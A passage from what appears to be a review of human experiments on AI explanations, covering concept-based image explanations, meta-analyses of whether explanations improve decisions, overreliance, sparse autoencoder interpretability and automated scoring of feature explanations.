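*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways to find these patterns. All three start from the numbers a network computes for each region of an image. Clustering sorts the regions into groups and treats each group as a pattern. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each region as a weighted sum of patterns, and the weights can be negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) also uses a weighted sum, but allows no negative numbers in the weights or the patterns.

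To measure faithfulness, the researchers rebuilt the network's numbers from the patterns and checked whether its outputs stayed the same. PCA did best, NMF came close and clustering was worst.

They then recruited 157 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one method and one network. Participants saw an image with one pattern highlighted, along with five rows of example patches, and chose the row that showed the same pattern. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives average accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

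| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, everyday objects | 74% (9) | 66% (14) | 38% (6) |
| Inception-V3, everyday objects | 63% (19) | 45% (13) | 40% (9) |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81% (8) | 79% (16) | 57% (12) |

NMF beat PCA in all three comparisons (p < 0.001), but it beat clustering significantly only with Inception-V3 (p = 0.019). The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%. This should not have created PCA's disadvantage, because excluding low scorers raises a weak group's average more than a strong group's.

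PCA was therefore the most faithful method and the hardest for people to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that negative weights are the cause. These networks represent patterns with positive numbers, so a "negative eye" has no visual meaning, even if it helps to reconstruct the network's numbers efficiently. Participants did not notice the problem. With ResNet-50 on everyday objects, the PCA group was as confident as the NMF group (78% for both) but was right about half as often.

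Participants did not have to predict the network's output, although the researchers call this task prediction. They could match two pictures of a beak without knowing whether beaks affected the output. The experiment is a good reason not to show people PCA patterns, but it does not establish that NMF patterns help anyone predict what the network will do.

### What held up in later experiments

*CRAFT* (2022) tested concept explanations using Colin and colleagues' harder design. Its method, also based on NMF, scored higher than all six heatmap methods on the husky and leaf images. Like them, it did not beat the group without explanations on the fox images. But the paper reused the heatmap scores from the earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to CRAFT or a heatmap method such as Grad-CAM.

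In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated this experimental design with 465 people recruited through Prolific. They compared their own method, VisionLogic, with CRAFT and an older clustering method called ACE. Before highlighting part of an image, VisionLogic blurs that part to check that it affects an internal feature. The researchers replaced the leaf images, which were no longer available, with images of otters and beavers. As before, the ratios compare each group with the group that saw no explanations.

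| | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Placebo | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's advantage over no explanation disappeared. It scored 0.89 here, whereas on the huskies it had scored above Grad-CAM's 1.34. One possible reason is that Geng and colleagues showed every method as boxes on the image, which is not how CRAFT normally presents its concepts. The groups were also small, with 18 to 45 people each.

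VisionLogic did significantly better than no explanation on the huskies (p = 0.03) but not on the otters and beavers (p = 0.16). Perfect predictions on the otters and beavers would have scored only 1.12, so there was hardly any room to improve.

As in the original experiment, none of the explanations helped people predict the model on the fox task. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because people without explanations were right 86% of the time, compared with about 60% in the original. The model or the images must have made prediction much easier, so the two fox tasks are less similar than they sound.

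Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran a successor to the matching task in *ConEx*, with 58 people using three methods each. The ConEx method starts from concepts that a language model proposes in words, such as "yellow beak". Participants matched 72% of the patterns from ConEx, 58% from ACE and 34% from MCD. MCD was more faithful than ACE in the computed tests but harder for people to use, as PCA had been. ConEx did best on both measures, so a designer does not necessarily have to trade faithfulness for ease of use.

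Both new winners were the researchers' own methods. Elisha and colleagues included the previous winner, Zhang and colleagues' NMF method, in their computed tests but not in this experiment, so nobody knows whether ConEx would beat it in a test with people.

### Explanations in words

Recent work on language models often replaces the human participants with another language model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) adapted the before-and-after design to three small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a second question about the same passage, first without and then with an explanation of the first answer. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

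| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Names the most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Names the most influential words | −1 to 1 |
| A language model's rewording of the most influential evidence | About 2 |
| The model's own explanation, written after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18 to 24 |

The reworded evidence read more smoothly than the fixed template that named the sentence, but helped much less. Step-by-step reasoning helped most. When GPT-5-mini read the reasoning of one model, Llama, it improved by 24 points at predicting Llama and by 18 at predicting the other two models. Most of the gain therefore probably came from information useful for predicting any model, such as the fact that the passage did not contain the answer.

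Choosing a format for people on this basis would be risky. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make their predictions without using the explanation, and people may also be unable to use an explanation that helps a language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore adds a user study to check its language-model judges, and instructs people to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own.

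### Using a ranking from another dataset

A format's rank depends partly on what people need to find out. Grad-CAM's broad patches of colour are enough to reveal that a model relies on snow, because people only need to see that the background matters. The leaves differ in details such as veins and edges, and Saliency may have done better there because it scores individual pixels. For the foxes, no location was informative enough. Nguyen and colleagues' similar images also failed when the classes looked alike, helping people with everyday objects but not with dog breeds.

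This suggests comparing datasets by the kind of evidence the model uses rather than by subject. If a hospital suspects that its X-ray classifier relies on a label in the corner of the image, the problem resembles the one in the husky dataset, so Grad-CAM is a sensible first choice. If the classifier has to distinguish two kinds of shadow in the same part of the lung, the fox results are more relevant, and heatmaps of any kind may not help.

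Failures also seem to be a better guide to choosing a method than single successes. PCA patterns did worse than NMF patterns with two networks and two sets of images, so a designer can reasonably drop PCA from the shortlist. CRAFT did better than no explanation on the huskies when its inventors tested it, but not when other researchers tested it with new participants and a new display.

The designer can then test the shortlist on the actual model. Colin and colleagues estimate a cost of about $50 per method and task. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, though they add that designing the study and its screens takes far more effort than paying participants. With 30 people per group and scores that vary as much as they did in Geng and colleagues' husky task, such a test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 13 percentage points. That sample is large enough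 to detect a benefit like Grad-CAM's on the huskies, which averaged 21 points, but far too small to distinguish SmoothGrad from Grad-CAM on the leaves, where the gap was between two and three points.

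## Explanation formats compared by the quality of decisions

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with plates of food, two explanation formats worked equally well for predicting the AI but differed when people had to make decisions. A designer whose users make decisions therefore also needs experiments that measure how often people decide correctly with each format.

### Advice with and without an explanation

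Advice can help without any explanation, so these experiments need a control group that sees the same advice alone. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) included such a group. Each of their 300 Mechanical Turk participants made 50 predictions, either about whether defendants would reoffend within two years or about whether people in census data had high incomes. On each task, 50 participants worked alone, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule explaining it.

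On the income task, people with explanations were significantly more accurate than people working alone. People who saw only the predictions also did better than those working alone, and the two groups with AI did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Without the predictions-only group, the improvement would have seemed to come from the explanations. On the reoffending task, no groups differed significantly. With 50 people per group, a one-tailed test has 80% power only for differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

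*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) similarly reports that four groups given explanations did no better than groups that saw only predictions. When tested again without the AI, participants did no better than before they had received any help, so they had apparently not learned the task from the explanations either.

Only 14 of the 200 people who had an AI's help in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment were more accurate than the AI. Nearly everyone else would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. When an AI is that much better than its users, an explanation could raise their accuracy just by persuading them to accept its predictions.

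### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in earlier experiments reporting a benefit from explanations, the AI alone had done better than people using it. They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain little by blindly agreeing with it. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

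The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people. Participants who worked on the beer or book reviews earned a bonus for beating the AI's accuracy.

When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance on any task. On the beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with highlights supporting the AI's answer.

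These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The second effect, overreliance, cancelled most of the benefit of the first. On the book reviews, however, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on books unaided, and that seeing them may have made participants more sceptical.

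They also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. At least on the logic questions, doubting the AI's answer was not enough, because people who rejected it still had to find the right one among the other three. Highlights chosen by a person instead of a program also made no significant difference to accuracy on the reviews, although more people said that the AI's help was useful (70% on the beer reviews, compared with 57% for confidence alone).

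The comparison in this experiment was demanding because confidence scores already give people some idea of when to doubt the AI. The model's original scores were unreliable, so the researchers had to correct them before showing them. An explanation might add more in a system without trustworthy confidence scores.

### Pooling the results

A single experiment of this size could miss a small benefit, but a meta-analysis can combine many such experiments. Because tasks differ in difficulty and in how much their scores vary, researchers first convert each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD), the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. On the beer reviews, the mean was 0.88 with explanations (standard deviation 0.06) and 0.89 without (standard deviation 0.05), so the SMD is about −0.01/0.055, or −0.18.

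The pooled SMD is a weighted average:

pooled SMD = Σ wᵢ dᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the SMD from comparison i, and vᵢ is its sampling variance, which is smaller in larger experiments. The true effect may also differ between experiments, for example because the tasks differ, and τ² is the variance of these true effects. A large τ² makes the weights more equal, because even a very large experiment measures the effect in only one setting.

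Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled results from nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Eleven comparisons between advice with and without explanations gave an average standardised mean difference of 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting was wider, from −0.59 to 0.74, so a designer could not have predicted from the average alone whether explanations would clearly help or clearly harm.

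Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did the same with 27 articles. All the experiments assigned different people to different kinds of support and measured the share of correct decisions. The comparison against no support covers about 4,600 participants, and the one against advice alone about 7,700.

| Advice with explanations compared with | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
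|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| **Advice alone, by the study's risk of bias** | | |
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| **Advice alone, by explanation format** | | |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

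In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 11 percentage points. On that scale, an SMD of 0.52 means almost six more correct decisions in every 100, and 0.09 means about one. So most of the improvement over working alone comes from the advice. One more correct decision in 100 could still matter to a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year, but the bank could hardly confirm the gain itself, because detecting an SMD of 0.09 takes about 1,500 people per group by the earlier sample-size formula.

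The results also varied more than chance would explain. I², the estimated share of the variation that is due to real differences between studies rather than sampling error, was 86% for the comparison with no support and 50% for the comparison with advice alone. When Haag removed five unusual results from the second comparison, I² fell to 15% and the average hardly changed (0.10). This suggests that a few settings produce most of the variation, though removing the most extreme results is bound to make the rest look more consistent.

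Even the small average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a checklist designed for randomised trials, which covers problems such as excluding participants after random assignment. The effect was largest in the four studies with a high risk. Without them, the SMD falls to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The paper calls the result for studies with "some concerns" significant (p = 0.02), but the interval for that result also includes zero, so either the p-value or the interval must be wrong. Either way, the average may still be too high, because the 17 studies with a low risk give an SMD of only 0.05.

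All these studies used accuracy as the outcome, so the pooled figure has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues identified. If the AI was more accurate than the participants in most of the experiments, they could have gained 0.09 just by agreeing with it more often. The meta-analysis cannot show whether explanations helped anyone catch a mistake.

### Why similar averages do not make the formats equal

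Haag found no significant difference between the three formats (p = 0.49) and concluded that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. The estimate for feature attribution is 0.13 higher than the estimate for counterfactuals, and the widths of the two intervals imply a margin of roughly 0.25 either way. Feature attribution could therefore be slightly worse than counterfactuals, or better by almost 0.4, which is far more than the average benefit of having an explanation at all. It would also be wrong to choose feature attribution because its interval is the only one that excludes zero, since the estimate for examples is nearly the same size and only less precise.

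Formats were also not assigned to tasks at random in these studies, so if counterfactuals happened to appear in harder tasks, that would lower their average. The categories are broad as well. Haag counted rules that guarantee an output as counterfactuals, although a rule describes which changes leave the output unchanged and a counterfactual describes a change that alters it.

An average can also combine a format's successes with its failures. Examples helped people reject wrong advice about food in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. But *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people followed confident but wrong AI advice more often with examples than with explanations based on features or rules.

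Explanations in the same format also vary in quality. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people used an AI that recognised activities in videos. Those who saw only the AI's answers performed significantly worse than those who also saw accurate explanations, but better than those who saw inaccurate ones. A designer choosing between a carefully tested heatmap and a hastily written counterfactual would therefore learn little from the average result for each format.

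Haag interprets the results to mean that an explanation works when its presentation fits the mental work a task requires. This is plausible, but none of the analyses measured fit, and almost any pattern of results could seem to confirm it after the fact. A more useful theory would predict which tasks are ones where explanations reduce overreliance.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, proposes that people check an AI's advice when the likely benefit is worth the effort, and otherwise accept it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. In many earlier experiments, the explanations did not make checking much easier. For instance, adding up the calories of each ingredient on a plate takes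 about as much work as estimating the whole meal.

To vary the effort, the researchers used mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy when working alone in pilots. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following it.

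In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of different sizes. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes (50 by 50), where finding the exit unaided takes a long time, it reduced this overreliance and increased accuracy. The result for medium mazes contradicted the researchers' prediction, and the researchers suggest that those mazes were not hard enough.

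Other experiments changed the explanation and the reward. When the AI described its path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The words gave the same information as the highlighted path but were tedious to check. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people, and only a few wrong suggestions each, the true rate may not be zero, but the effect was clearly large.

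Participants also overrelied on the AI less when the bonus per correct maze was 50 cents rather than one cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents on average with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. Many participants in online experiments also have little to gain from checking, which may be part of the reason explanations have so often failed to help.

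The mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because a path to the exit proves that the exit is right and anyone can check that the path crosses no walls. Most explanations of a lending model provide no such proof of whether an applicant will repay. If a feature attribution shows that two missed payments led to a refusal, the loan officer can quickly confirm in the file that the payments were missed, but not that the model gave them the right weight. The experiments therefore support explanations that lead users to a fact they can verify, and give reason to expect a benefit only for mistakes that such a check would reveal.

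### Advice from language models

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such justifications on 308 people, who answered eight difficult two-choice questions with the help of prepared answers. Half of the prepared answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

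| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw no explanations or sources agreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as the maze experiments would suggest, since a link gives people a way to check. But people clicked a link on only about a quarter of the questions that offered one.

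Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed the wrong answer less often when the explanation contained a contradiction. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it comes from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. It also suggests that training a model to write more consistent explanations may make its errors harder to catch.

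*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, tested whether people use advice better when they can see its parts. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 based on photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations. The advice was right for 75% of the cars.

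| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate advice for photographs and specifications | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People who saw the fullest display made the most accurate decisions overall, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw the least. Their accuracy was higher because the AI was right more often than they were. Every group would have done better by always following the AI's advice. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the fullest display would lower their accuracy once the AI was right less than about 47% of the time.

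Most of the effect of the separate advice came from cars on which the photographs and specifications led to the same conclusion. For these cars, showing the agreement reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two conclusions conflicted, showing the conflict had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not predict accuracy, and participants received no feedback that could have taught them this. Trusting agreement was therefore a reasonable mistake, and it could be helpful in a system where agreement does predict accuracy. Before displaying agreement, a designer should check on past cases whether the advice is right more often when its parts agree.

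Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the advice's reliability. Similarly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* proposes written explanations of where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. Such an explanation gives the reader a reason to doubt a particular answer, whereas an ordinary justification supports whatever answer the model gave. An experiment on these explanations should include a group that sees only a confidence score, because in Bansal and colleagues' experiments people outperformed the AI with the score alone.

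Another proposal is to let people question the model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Bohlen, 2026) compared a conversational assistant with a question-and-answer format for explaining a model that made systematic errors. In a preliminary test with 42 people, both groups made better predictions than the model, which shows that people can correct a model's systematic errors. The test found no difference between the formats, but with about 21 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Both groups had help understanding the model, so measuring the effect of that help would require a third group that saw only the model's predictions.

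## Human tests of network features and language-model reasoning

The experiments so far tested explanations of a model's outputs, but other researchers want to explain a network's internal parts. An image network contains thousands of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, for every image. An explanation of a unit might be "This unit detects dogs' faces." Researchers can test this explanation by forward simulation, in which they ask people to predict which images will activate the unit.

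### Synthetic images and photographs

Feature visualisation is a popular way to show what a unit detects. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, which often produces recognisable shapes. A simpler method is to show the photographs that activate the unit most. Photographs contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so many researchers expected synthetic images to isolate the relevant feature better.

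Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthetic images with photographs as explanations of units in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found a larger gap in accuracy (72% against 91%).

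Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats natural images. This is fair for that purpose, but synthetic images may still be better at showing which part of a photograph matters. For example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit detects.

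Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with a counterfactual task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of each photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each copy with a grey or coloured square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more. Five groups of 50 people from Mechanical Turk each saw a different kind of reference image, or none.

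| Reference images | Which photograph activates the unit? (2020) | Which covered copy activates it more? (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's utility as the increase in correct predictions compared with having no explanation. Synthetic images increased correct predictions by about 30 percentage points in the first task but only 7 in the second. People needed the images even less than the 7-point gain suggests, because they would have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible.

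Photographs were also no longer the better format. The researchers had repeated the original task on Mechanical Turk and found the same advantage for photographs, so the change of participants probably does not explain the difference. As in Buçinca and colleagues' study with plates of food, the better format depended on the task. Researchers have good reason to use photographs to predict which other photographs will activate a unit, but neither format helps much in predicting the effect of covering part of an image.

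### Larger networks are not easier to interpret

A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has enough units to give each feature its own. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine image networks with more than 1,900 people. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each network and asked participants which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly.

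With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for each of the nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. This is good evidence that scale brought no large benefit within the range tested, but weaker evidence about networks with billions of parameters.

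The 80% also makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the test photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the networks, people became much less accurate at predicting the units' behaviour, and with synthetic images their accuracy fell almost to chance.

The researchers also looked for properties that make a unit easy to interpret. They found no meaningful link with sparseness. Units that activated for only a few images were not clearly easier to interpret than others. This is a reason to test whether people find sparse features easier to understand before assuming that they do.

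### A sparsity penalty for internal features

Some units activate for unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers. One proposed reason is that a network represents more features than it has units, by spreading each feature over several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these features. It describes the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the simplest version of its training loss:

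‖v − v̂‖² + λ ‖φ(v)‖₁

Here v is the list of activations for one input, v̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of v, and φ(v) contains the activations of the dictionary features. The second term is an L1 penalty, as in the lasso, but it shrinks feature activations instead of model coefficients. Increasing λ leaves fewer features active for each input and usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K most active features.

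The penalty therefore regularises a description of the model without changing the model itself. Using it for interpretability assumes that people will find sparse features easier to understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a sparse and accurate reconstruction does not guarantee this.

### What people can do with sparse features

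*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted the word-intrusion test that Chang and colleagues used for topic models. A rater sees five short passages, four of which activate the same feature, and picks the one that does not. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Raters averaged 65% accuracy on 56 features from a small language model, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

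Most of these features therefore had a pattern that a person could recognise, even without a written description. However, the raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew the method well. All the autoencoders kept 32 features active at a time, so the test cannot show whether a stronger or weaker preference for sparsity would have produced clearer features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a larger study, in which 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing. The paper also computes a "monosemanticity" score for each feature, which is high if the images that activate the feature resemble one another. The majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time.

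According to this score, the best autoencoder features were far more focused than the best original units, and the largest dictionaries had the highest-scoring features. But a dictionary with 64 times as many features has many more chances to contain a very high-scoring one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with concepts that people had labelled in images. It found that larger dictionaries could match those concepts less well, and it recommends moderate sizes. The two papers used different measures, so a designer choosing a dictionary size would need to run human tests on randomly chosen features from dictionaries of several sizes.

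Impressions are less useful for this purpose because people can be confident about patterns they often fail to match, as Zhang and colleagues found. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) collected impressions from 16 students without specialist knowledge, who labelled features and ordinary units as interpretable, perhaps interpretable or not.

Recognising a feature is also different from using it to repair a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats usefulness for repair as a separate measure, "debugging utility". There is less human evidence on repair than on recognition. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five PhD students tried a tool for exploring a classifier's features, but the pilot mainly tested usability.

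### How well automated scores agree with people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, so researchers usually replace the participants with language models. One model writes an explanation of a feature, and another uses it to predict where the feature activates. The accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score.

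Paulo and Belrose gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same intruder test as the human raters. The rank correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.85 across the 56 features. The two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 on a smaller set. A strong language model could therefore rank features about as consistently as a second human rater. A small Llama model's scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with the human scores.

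*C²R* (2026), which proposes another regulariser for sparse autoencoders, had three people predict activations for 30 features. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched the annotators' 97.3% of the time, but its feature scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with theirs. The agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the features were active, because two judges who nearly always answer "inactive" will often agree. The correlation is more relevant to ranking features, but with 30 features, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

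People agreed with the monosemanticity score 93.5% of the time when two features' scores were far apart, but only 55.7% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore be used to identify a clearly muddled feature, but it is barely better than chance for choosing between two with similar scores.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) checked an automated ranking of methods for describing ordinary units in image networks. Earlier crowd tests had shown people only the images that activated a unit most. If a unit detects dogs, "animal" fits all of those images, although many other animals do not activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore had people mark which images showed the described concept across a wider range of activations, and measured how strongly the marks correlated with the unit's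 activation. They tested five methods on 100 units in each of two networks, for $720.

The same method came first in the automated and human tests on both networks. On one network, all five methods ranked in the same order in both tests. On the other, one method moved from fourth place to second when the researchers used only human ratings, although its lead over the third-placed method was well within the margin of error. For these methods, the automated score was good for identifying the best one but less reliable for ordering those in the middle.

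An automated test can also contain clues unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests in which a language model reads an explanation and judges whether the marked words in a passage fit it. For 500 features of GPT-2, a small language model, the passages that activated a feature were usually centred on the word that activated it most. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the testing program's code, but a rule that only counted the marks did almost as well.

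The language models showed little sign of using these clues, and Chen did not show that the clues change which features score highest. But a high score on such a test does not by itself show that an explanation is good. Chen recommends also scoring the features with shuffled explanations, which work like a placebo group. On ordinary text without the position clue, one scorer's correlation with the true activations was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the scorer was clearly using the explanations.

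Chiaburu and colleagues found that standard metrics for sparse autoencoders on images did not correlate with one another or with an automated interpretability score. Designers therefore cannot assume that an autoencoder chosen for its sparsity or reconstruction error will also do well on tests of understanding.

### Does research on model internals need lay participants?

Borowski and colleagues describe a "natural science" approach, in which researchers study one network at length for its own sake and make falsifiable empirical claims about it. For example, they can test a claim that certain units detect curves by altering those units and recording what changes. If the correct account of a network takes an expert a month to understand, a crowd worker's failure to understand it in ten minutes is not evidence that the account is wrong.

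This is a good objection to using lay tests as a general standard for research on model internals. But researchers interpret feature visualisations too, and a misleading one can lead them to a false hypothesis. Expertise also seems to help less than one might expect. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and lay people (p = 0.44), although 23 participants were too few to rule out a modest difference. In the task with covered photographs, two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

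Whether researchers need a human test therefore depends on their claim. If they claim a feature causes a certain output, they can test this by intervening on the network. If they prefer sparse features because people can understand them, they need evidence from people. Those people may be other researchers rather than the public.

### What readers infer from written reasoning

Readers may use a language model's written explanation of one answer to predict how it will answer other questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation counterfactually simulatable if such predictions are correct. Suppose a lending model refuses an applicant and writes that it refuses anyone with two missed payments. A reader will expect it to refuse a high-income applicant with two missed payments as well. If the model approves that applicant, the explanation was misleading.

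They propose two measures, precision and generality. Precision is how often readers' predictions match the model's outputs in cases where the explanation seems to apply. Generality is how varied those cases are. Both are needed because an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question could be precise but teach readers very little. They found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had low precision, and that precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

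Many newer models write step-by-step reasoning before they answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences influenced a later one. The researchers took reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

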